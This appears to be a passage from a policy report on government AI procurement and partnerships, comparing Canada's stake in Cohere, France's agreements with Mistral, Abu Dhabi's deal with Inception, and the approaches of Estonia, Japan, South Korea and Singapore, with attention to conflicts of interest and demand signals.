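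Some startups can't afford to take part even when they have the same information. Suppose ten equally good firms reach the final round for a £6 million contract that would bring the winner a profit of £300,000. Each has a 10% chance of winning, which is worth £30,000 on average, but a bid costs £40,000, so a startup can expect to lose £10,000 by bidding. If the department pays each finalist £15,000, the startup can expect to gain £5,000 instead. The payments cost £150,000 in total, or 2.5% of the contract. Clifford proposed payments of this kind in the action plan.

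| Remedy | Unequal information | Biased ground rules | Impaired objectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published problem statements | Helps a lot | Helps if they describe results, not products | No effect |
| Open calls | Helps | Helps, because officials hear of alternatives | No effect |
| Equal release of briefing material | Helps most, if prompt | Little effect | No effect |
| Paid participation | Little effect alone | Helps a little, by keeping more firms involved | No effect |

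None of these would stop Larch's engineers from assessing their own tool. To prevent that, the department needs its own specialists or a paid tester with no product to sell.

Openness can also make companies say less. If Larch knows that Brindle will read the minutes, it will tell officials little more about its next model than it would put in a press release, and the department will lose much of the advance knowledge it wanted from the partnership. This loss is serious, but a department can avoid most of it by publishing its own needs and data while keeping the company's plans confidential, since most of the unfairness to rivals comes from what officials say. American rules already require similar confidentiality from contractors, which must agree to protect any secrets of other companies they see while advising the government.

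Sometimes one conversation reveals both a supplier's plans and the department's needs. Suppose Larch says in confidence that its next model will read handwritten letters cheaply, and the department decides to add handwriting to its requirements. Explaining the change would reveal Larch's plans, but saying nothing until the tender would give Brindle only six weeks to catch up. The department can instead publish the new requirement early without giving the reason. Brindle might guess what Larch is working on, but Larch would lose less than if officials published the minutes.

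## What do other countries do?

Some governments openly favour one AI company because it is domestic. Canada is buying shares in one, and the French armed forces have a three-year agreement with another. Countries without a leading AI company usually deal with foreign laboratories, pay several local firms to compete, or build their own tools around other people's models.

### Canada buys into Cohere

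In March 2025 the Canadian government finalised a contribution of up to C$240 million to a C$725 million project to give Cohere, a Toronto developer of language models, computing power in Canada (Government of Canada, 2025). In August two Canadian ministers signed a memorandum of understanding with the company, two months after it made a similar agreement with Britain.

Under the MoU, officials and Cohere would explore uses of AI in the public service and build up Canada's ability to use and export the technology. The procurement minister, Joël Lightbound, described both aims of a standing partnership in *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (Government of Canada, 2025). He wanted officials to understand the technology better and the government to be "a strong market for Canadian AI solutions". The signal of demand was still weak. Hemmadi (2025)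 reported in *Ottawa will look at Cohere's tools* that the MoU was non-binding and came with no money, and a spokesperson for the AI minister spoke only of discussing "potential future testing or evaluation".

Besides its MoU with Cohere, the Canadian government signed one in December 2025 with Coveo, a Québec firm whose products include search tools for large organisations (Government of Canada, 2025). Cohere also signed an exploratory agreement with the province of Québec in June 2026 (McLauchlan, 2026).

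The big change came on 29 October 2026, when Prime Minister Mark Carney announced that Canada would invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere's shares. Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) lists what the company promised in return:

- at least 1,000 new technical jobs in Canada by 2030
- at least C$1.7 billion for additional computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030
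- to remain incorporated and headquartered in Canada
- research partnerships, and opportunities for students and graduates
- continued work with the Canadian AI Safety Institute

None of these promises gives the institute access to a model before release. They are mostly about jobs and investment, so the government has paid mainly for a company to stay and grow, rather than to find out what it will build next.

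The government will pay in stages and report regularly on Cohere's progress. Paying in stages lets it hold back money if the company falls behind, but doing so would hurt a firm in which it owns shares. The main targets run to 2030, so much of the money may be paid out before anyone knows whether Cohere has met them.

*Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that Canada Development Investment Corporation, the state company that negotiated the deal, declined to disclose the terms. Cohere was trying to raise C$7 billion at a valuation of C$35.7 billion, so Canada's C$1.6 billion would buy about 4.5% of the company if that valuation includes the new money, and about 3.7% if it doesn't. Neither stake would give Canada much control unless the terms include special rights, such as a veto over moving the headquarters.

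Adam Chambers, a Conservative MP, asked what gap the Canadian government was filling by investing in Cohere when private investors were already willing to pay. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, gives a partial answer in *Why Canada invested in Cohere* (Soltys, 2026). He wants to give AI companies reasons to stay in Canada after the loss of the chip firms Taalas and Tenstorrent. That aim would justify paying for a promise to stay, but the public can't judge the price without knowing what happens if Cohere breaks the promise or someone buys the company. Leslyn Lewis, the Conservatives' AI critic, has asked about both.

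### An owner that is also a customer

Lucy Hargreaves of Build Canada, a policy group, complained that the Canadian government was becoming "the owner, the funder, the customer and the regulator" of the same companies. The British government has a similar conflict of interest because it invests in chip firms it also buys from, but Canada's stake is much larger.

Even a small stake could give the government a reason to favour Cohere, because investors often value a fast-growing firm at many times its annual revenue. If Canada owned 4% and overpaid the company by C$10 million, its share of that money would be only C$400,000. But if investors valued Cohere at 30 times revenue (an invented figure), an extra C$10 million of annual sales would add C$300 million to the company's value and C$12 million to Canada's stake. On paper, the government would gain more than it paid in the first year. An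 official who reports on the investment shouldn't also choose which company gets the contract.

The problem became more concrete in September 2026, when Carney appointed Patrick Pichette, a former chief financial officer of Google, to run Digital Transformation Canada. The new agency is supposed to speed up AI adoption in government and use public purchasing to support Canadian technology firms. Pichette had been on Cohere's board and had worked at Inovia Capital, a Cohere investor.

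Patrick Pichette told a parliamentary committee on 19 November that he had left Cohere's board when he took his government job and had not been in contact with the company since (McIntyre, 2026, *MPs grill Patrick Pichette over his ties to Cohere*). He said his Inovia investments would go "in the coming weeks" into a blind trust, whose manager doesn't tell the owner what it holds. The agency's new chief operating officer would take any decisions involving Cohere. Pichette said he had known about the investment talks before he joined the government, but had played no part in Inovia's latest investment.

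These safeguards have gaps. Two months into the job, Pichette still hadn't put his investments in the trust. He said he didn't know whether Inovia was still invested in Cohere, though the October announcement named Inovia as an investor. A chief operating officer normally reports to the chief executive, so the person deciding about Cohere probably works for the person who has to stay out of the decision. Recusal is also hard to apply for the same reason as in Matt Clifford's case. A decision about whether to buy a search tool from Coveo, for example, would also affect Cohere.

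Cohere is doing well. It has 300 customers, 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to Trinh (2026), in *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI*. In September it signed a merger agreement with the German developer Aleph Alpha, subject to regulators' approval (Potter (2026), in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*). Results for the public service are harder to find. Collins (2026), in *Disguise Canadian?*, reported that the government hired three companies for a procurement chatbot and described them as Ottawa-based, although their headquarters were abroad. Canada has shown strong support for its AI industry, but there isn't yet equally strong evidence that departments will buy Canadian products.

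### The French armed forces and Mistral

France moved from a statement of intent to a contract with an AI company in nine months. The defence ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, arranged to sign a protocol with the Paris developer Mistral AI on 4 March 2025, with a view to a "strategic rapprochement", according to the Ministère des Armées' *Inauguration du pôle recherche de l'AMIAD par Sébastien Lecornu, ministre des Armées* (2025). On 16 December the ministry awarded Mistral a three-year framework agreement. The agreement's value is undisclosed, according to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*.

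France's armed forces ministry has awarded Mistral AI a framework agreement that is open to all the armed services and to public bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission and the navy's hydrographic service. Marchandon (2026) reported in *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* that Mistral's tools will run on France's own infrastructure and that the company will fine-tune its models (train them further) on defence data.

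Running the models on French computers gives the ministry some protection against a sudden break with Mistral. The company can't simply switch off a copy that the ministry runs itself, though the ministry would still need help to update it. The data could also be valuable to Mistral, just as police video was to Chinese facial-recognition firms. Its value depends on whether Mistral may reuse what it learns in products for other customers, which is unclear from the announcements.

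AMIAD probably learns more about its supplier's technology than most public buyers do, because it does research with the company. Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) mentions joint work on robotics, embedded systems and models that handle images as well as text. Engineers who work together see which approaches fail, which a salesperson has little reason to mention. AMIAD also has specialists who can understand what Mistral tells them. The ministry set up AMIAD in May 2024 under a defence AI strategy with a 2024 budget of €130 million.

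*« Un véritable changement de paradigme »* (Thierry, 2026) reports that, by October 2026, the partnership was using Mistral's technology to help draft arms contracts and plan naval missions, and in Pendragon, a unit of military robots. Contract drafting needs particular care because, if officials used a Mistral model to write the requirements for an AI system, they could be using one bidder's product to set the rules of the competition. They could avoid this by using a different model, or none, for contracts that Mistral might bid for.

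### Faster purchases and national champions

On 19 June 2026, France's defence minister, Catherine Vautrin, declared defence AI an essential security interest. Under EU law, this lets France use exceptional purchasing procedures, which Vautrin expects to cut the time some purchases take from months to weeks. In the Ministère des Armées' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), she also said the change would bring in promising start-ups faster.

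That could happen, but quick procedures with less competition also suit a company the ministry already knows. The declaration covers AI in systems used to apply or suppress force. That clearly includes a targeting system but probably not an assistant that summarises maintenance manuals, so the ministry should still be able to use normal competition for much of its office software.

France's arms procurement agency, the DGA, has begun a second reform that should help rivals more. It is reviewing its contract clauses so that it can require open architectures, meaning systems that can accept components from other suppliers. According to La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026), the aim is to let start-ups and AMIAD add their own AI to equipment that large defence firms build. The reform resembles Clifford's contemplation clauses, but it opens the system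 to other firms instead of asking the existing contractor to look for something better.

A national partner can be a disadvantage abroad. France sought European money for Arcadia, a command-and-control programme involving Mistral and the defence companies Thales and Safran. La Lettre's *IA militaire* (2026) reported that the bid failed because the project was, for now, too exclusively French. The projects that won funding each involved about ten companies from several countries.

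### A trial designed to guide a purchase

France's civil service also works with Mistral, through DINUM, the government's central digital directorate. A November 2025 agreement between DINUM and the economy ministry is unusually clear about what officials wanted to learn. They would test Mistral's commercial models until June 2026 and record how staff used them and what staff needed, to guide purchasing decisions from mid-2026. The economy ministry's share of the cost was capped at €129,849 (Ministère de l'économie, *Convention de délégation de gestion*, 2025).

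The French trial had an end date, a budget and a decision that would follow from it. Clifford wanted this from his pilot phase, and the British memoranda have nothing so specific. Public employees received 10,000 licences for the AI assistant from December 2025, and a team of behavioural scientists studied how they used it, what they thought of it and how it affected their work (DITP's *Expérimentation de l'Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026)).

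On 16 June 2026 the government then extended the assistant to about a million state employees, 100 times as many as in the trial, according to Boursorama's *Fonction publique* (2026). The evaluation is dated the same month, so ministers can't have had long to consider the final results. Mistral AI hopes the assistant will eventually reach all 5.7 million public servants, according to its *French Ministry of Digital Transition* (2026).

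The government also barred staff from using tools such as ChatGPT, to protect sensitive data (Imperatrice, 2026, *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires*). This is a very strong demand signal to Mistral, but it weakens the state's position. Officials can't easily tell from daily work whether a rival is better, and Mistral knows they can't threaten to move to OpenAI. The state could regain some bargaining power by regularly testing foreign models on harmless data and by keeping an open-weight model ready.

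Three French government inspectorates found that the state's spending on AI was low and fragmented. *AI and the public administration* (IGAS, 2026) puts commitments for 2023 to 2025 at €8.7 million for DINUM, €26.2 million for ministries and €18.7 million for France Travail, the employment service. The total of €53.6 million over three years is small for a government trying to support a national AI company through its purchases. The inspectorates also wanted the state to update its method for evaluating digital projects, because it leaves out indirect costs and the effects of a project's growth, which matter a great deal when a tool goes from 10,000 users to a million.

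DINUM also talks to other suppliers. In September 2026 two ministers signed a pact with software industry groups that promises more dialogue between the state and the whole sector (DINUM's *Pacte Numérique et IA*). Smaller firms don't have a million users, but the pact gives them a channel to the state.

### France's rules for former ministers

Cédric O was the French minister for digital affairs from 2019 to May 2022 and later co-founded Mistral, as he told MPs under oath at an Assemblée nationale hearing. France has a stricter procedure for such moves than the one Britain used for Clifford. For three years after leaving office, a former minister must ask an independent authority, the HATVP, before taking paid work with a company. O was still within that period when Mistral was founded in 2023.

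HATVP's *Délibération n° 2024-187 du 9 juillet 2024* (2024) shows how the rules applied to O's later plan to join the board of a different company, Solocal. The authority first checked whether O had supervised Solocal or been involved in contracts with it during his last three years as a minister. Joining a company after such involvement is a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison and a €200,000 fine. O had done neither, so the authority approved the move with conditions. He could not approach his former departments on Solocal's behalf until May 2025, or lobby former ministerial colleagues and their staff until three years after they had stopped working together.

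The procedure puts the decision outside the department concerned and sets dates that anyone can check. But this rule covers former members of the government, so it wouldn't have applied to an adviser like Clifford. It also can't stop serving ministers from favouring a company because they want France to have a successful AI industry.

### Abu Dhabi gives a supplier the purchasing system

In February 2026 Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement signed an agreement with Inception, part of G42, the emirate's main AI group. The two will develop and introduce AI tools across government, beginning with procurement and recruitment. The Department of Government Enablement (2026) wants Abu Dhabi to have the world's first "AI-native government" by 2027. It already had more than 100 uses of AI in operation and a pipeline of more than 200. It expects Inception's procurement tools to account for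 about 25 uses and the recruitment tools for at least 10.

The department has chosen a supplier and a deadline, so its demand is far more credible than that of a government that has only agreed to explore possibilities. It also learns by building the tools with the company. It calls this "domain rewiring", which means asking how officials would organise a whole area of work if they were starting today with AI. But a process designed around one company's tools can be very expensive to move to another's.

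The procurement tools will register suppliers, help write requests for proposals, assist in negotiations and analyse contracts. Inception's software will therefore be involved in almost every stage of awarding contracts for which its rivals or other G42 companies might bid. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, so the supplier and the state are closely linked.

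The department did not announce a price or any rule on conflicts of interest. At a minimum, it could keep Inception's staff from seeing rivals' bids and use other software whenever a G42 company competes. It would also need independent specialists to check that the tools don't rank suppliers unfairly, perhaps by giving the tools identical bids under different company names.

### Agreements with foreign laboratories

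A country without a leading AI company can sign an agreement with a foreign one. In May 2025, OpenAI made this a standard offer with OpenAI for Countries, a programme to help governments build data centres, adapt ChatGPT to local needs and support start-ups. In return, partner countries are supposed to invest in Stargate, OpenAI's international data-centre project. The programme's first Stargate site was in Abu Dhabi, with the Emirati company G42 as the builder, so a government with a domestic partner may also want a foreign one.

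Estonia agreed with OpenAI in February 2025, before the programme had a name, that the company would supply its secondary schools with a version of ChatGPT for education, starting with 16- and 17-year-olds that September. Estonia has only about 1.4 million people, so its schools can't bring OpenAI much revenue. But a national school system makes a good demonstration for larger countries, which gives a small state more bargaining power than its budget would.

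Estonian officials can learn how students and teachers use the tool, which helps them plan education, but they learn little about OpenAI's next model. The main risk is that a generation of students gets used to one product, much as American agencies did when ChatGPT cost them $1. A small country can limit that risk by teaching skills that work with any assistant and by letting a second company supply some schools.

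Japan has kept more control over the product. Its Digital Agency built Gennai, an AI tool for government staff, and in October 2025 announced a collaboration with OpenAI to offer the company's models through it. Because the agency owns the tool, it can in principle add or replace a model without retraining staff. Later that month, Japan's AI Safety Institute signed a memorandum with Anthropic on evaluating AI systems. As in the United States, one body handles the use of models and another handles testing, and each can work with a different company.

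In 2026, Australia also signed a memorandum with Anthropic on AI safety research. *Launching the Buy Australian AI Partnership Program* (Leaver, 2026) describes the country's separate programme to find customers for its own AI firms. ANZ, Westpac and other financial companies show start-ups how a large organisation judges risk, security and value for money, and find out what local firms can do.

This is a two-way exchange like the one Clifford proposed, except that the buyers are private. It could help a start-up learn how banks buy technology, and some of those lessons would also apply to government departments. But the programme creates no public demand, because the Australian government isn't a customer.

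### South Korea's elimination rounds

South Korea has several companies that can build large language models, and its government had them compete for its support. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI and Upstage. It offered them computing power, data and help with hiring researchers, and planned to evaluate them about every six months and drop the weakest. The goal was a Korean model that performs at least 95% as well as the world's best.

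The ministry eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI in the first evaluation, in January 2026. Naver is one of the country's largest technology companies, so its removal showed that the ministry would carry out its threat to eliminate teams. The main reason was that Naver had used a component from a Chinese model, although the programme required teams to develop their models independently. The ministry then opened a place for a new team.

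Competition gives officials better information than a briefing does. When several teams take the same tests, the government can compare their results, and each team has a reason to point out weaknesses in its rivals' claims. Competition also discourages exaggerated promises, because a team that promises too much can lose its support six months later. But teams will concentrate on whatever the ministry measures, and a model can do well in an evaluation without being much use to a hospital or tax office.

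It is also an expensive way to learn. Suppose each team costs the same to support in every round, and a government starts with five teams and drops one after each of the first three rounds. Over four rounds it pays for 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 14 team-rounds, compared with 4 if it had backed a single company from the start. The extra money protects the government against choosing the wrong company and leaves it with two suppliers at the end, which could easily be worth the cost if it plans to use the models for years.

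Canada's list of pre-qualified AI suppliers is a cheaper way to keep several companies involved. Dozens of small and medium-sized firms applied to join before the 30 September deadline, according to the IJF, a Canadian journalism organisation. A place on the list improves a firm's chance of a government contract but doesn't guarantee one. In the investment condition, the list raises q a little for many firms, whereas the Cohere investment gives one firm a great deal of money.

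The list also helps officials find out which firms sell which products. Unlike the Korean evaluations, it can't show how well the products work, because firms can join without competing on a common task.

### Singapore builds its own tools

Singapore relies less on any one supplier because its government employs many engineers, most of them at the Government Technology Agency (GovTech). They built Pair, a chat assistant for public officers that uses models from outside companies. Japan built Gennai and Britain built Redbox with a similar design.

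A government with such a team can negotiate as an informed buyer. Its engineers can test a new model on real tasks within days of release, so they don't have to rely on the company's claims about it. They also know roughly what a tool would cost to build themselves, which limits what a supplier can charge.

GovTech also holds an annual briefing to tell the whole industry what the government plans to buy. In 2024, GovTech estimated that the government would spend S$3.3 billion on information technology that financial year. Because the figure is published, a start-up with no contacts in government can plan around it.

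In-house engineers still can't test the next model before it exists. Those who have built a tool may also be reluctant to admit that a commercial product is better. This is a conflict of interest even though no company is involved, and a department could handle it as it would a supplier's, by asking someone else to compare the two.

### How the approaches compare

| Arrangement | Main instrument | What officials can learn | Demand signal | Main conflict |
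|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada and Cohere | Non-binding MoU (2025), then up to C$1.6 billion for shares (2026) | Possible uses; progress on jobs and investment | Strong support for the company, less certain purchases | Owner and customer of the same firm |
| French armed forces and Mistral | Three-year framework agreement (December 2025), value undisclosed | Technical knowledge from joint research | Strong: the agreement covers the whole ministry | A supplier's tool helps to draft contracts |
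| French civil service and Mistral | Trial with 10,000 licences, then about a million users (June 2026) | How staff use the tool and what they need | Very strong, with rival tools barred | Industrial policy may outweigh test results |
| Abu Dhabi and Inception | Development agreement (February 2026), no sum announced | How to redesign whole processes | Strong, with a 2027 target | A supplier's tools help to run procurement |
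| Estonia and OpenAI | Education agreement (February 2025) | How students and teachers use AI | One national school system | Students get used to one product |
| Japan and OpenAI | Collaboration on a government-owned tool (October 2025) | How models perform in staff's daily work | Access to government users, but replaceable | Limited if the agency tests rivals |
| South Korea and several teams | Public support with elimination rounds (from August 2025) | Comparable results from competing firms | Strong, but only for teams that survive | Teams may build for the test |
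| Singapore's GovTech | In-house development and published spending plans | Its own test results and costs | Strong and open to all suppliers | Engineers may prefer their own tools |

### What a domestic company changes

Canada could ask Cohere to keep its headquarters in the country because Cohere was already based there, but Estonia can't ask that of OpenAI. A domestic company is also more likely to depend on its own government for money, data or a first large customer, so officials have more influence over it. A foreign government also can't as easily order it to withhold a model, as the US government reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to withhold one from Britain.

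But the strongest models still come from American laboratories, not Canadian or French ones. Officials who work closely with Cohere or Mistral therefore get good information about that company's next product, but only a partial view of what the best AI will be able to do. France limited that view further by barring its staff from using the leading American tools. Singapore has no comparable company to protect, so it can let its engineers try everything on the market.

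Money and size also matter. Canada could offer C$1.6 billion and South Korea could support five teams at once, but Estonia could do neither. Small states have fewer ways to influence what a company builds, though they can often introduce a product nationally much faster than large states can.

Most of the other differences come from choice. Canada could publish the terms of its stake, and Abu Dhabi could publish a conflict-of-interest rule, and neither would need a better AI company to do so. A country that buys entirely from foreign laboratories could copy France's review of the jobs ministers take after leaving office, or its plan to record what staff need before deciding what to buy. It could also own the tool its staff use, as Japan does. The EU also chose to give itself the legal power to demand information from AI companies, though that power depends on a market large enough that companies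 don't want to leave.

South Korea already had capable AI companies, but its government is also spending money to improve them. Having a frontier company at home may therefore be partly the result of policy, although a government can spend heavily for years and still not get one.
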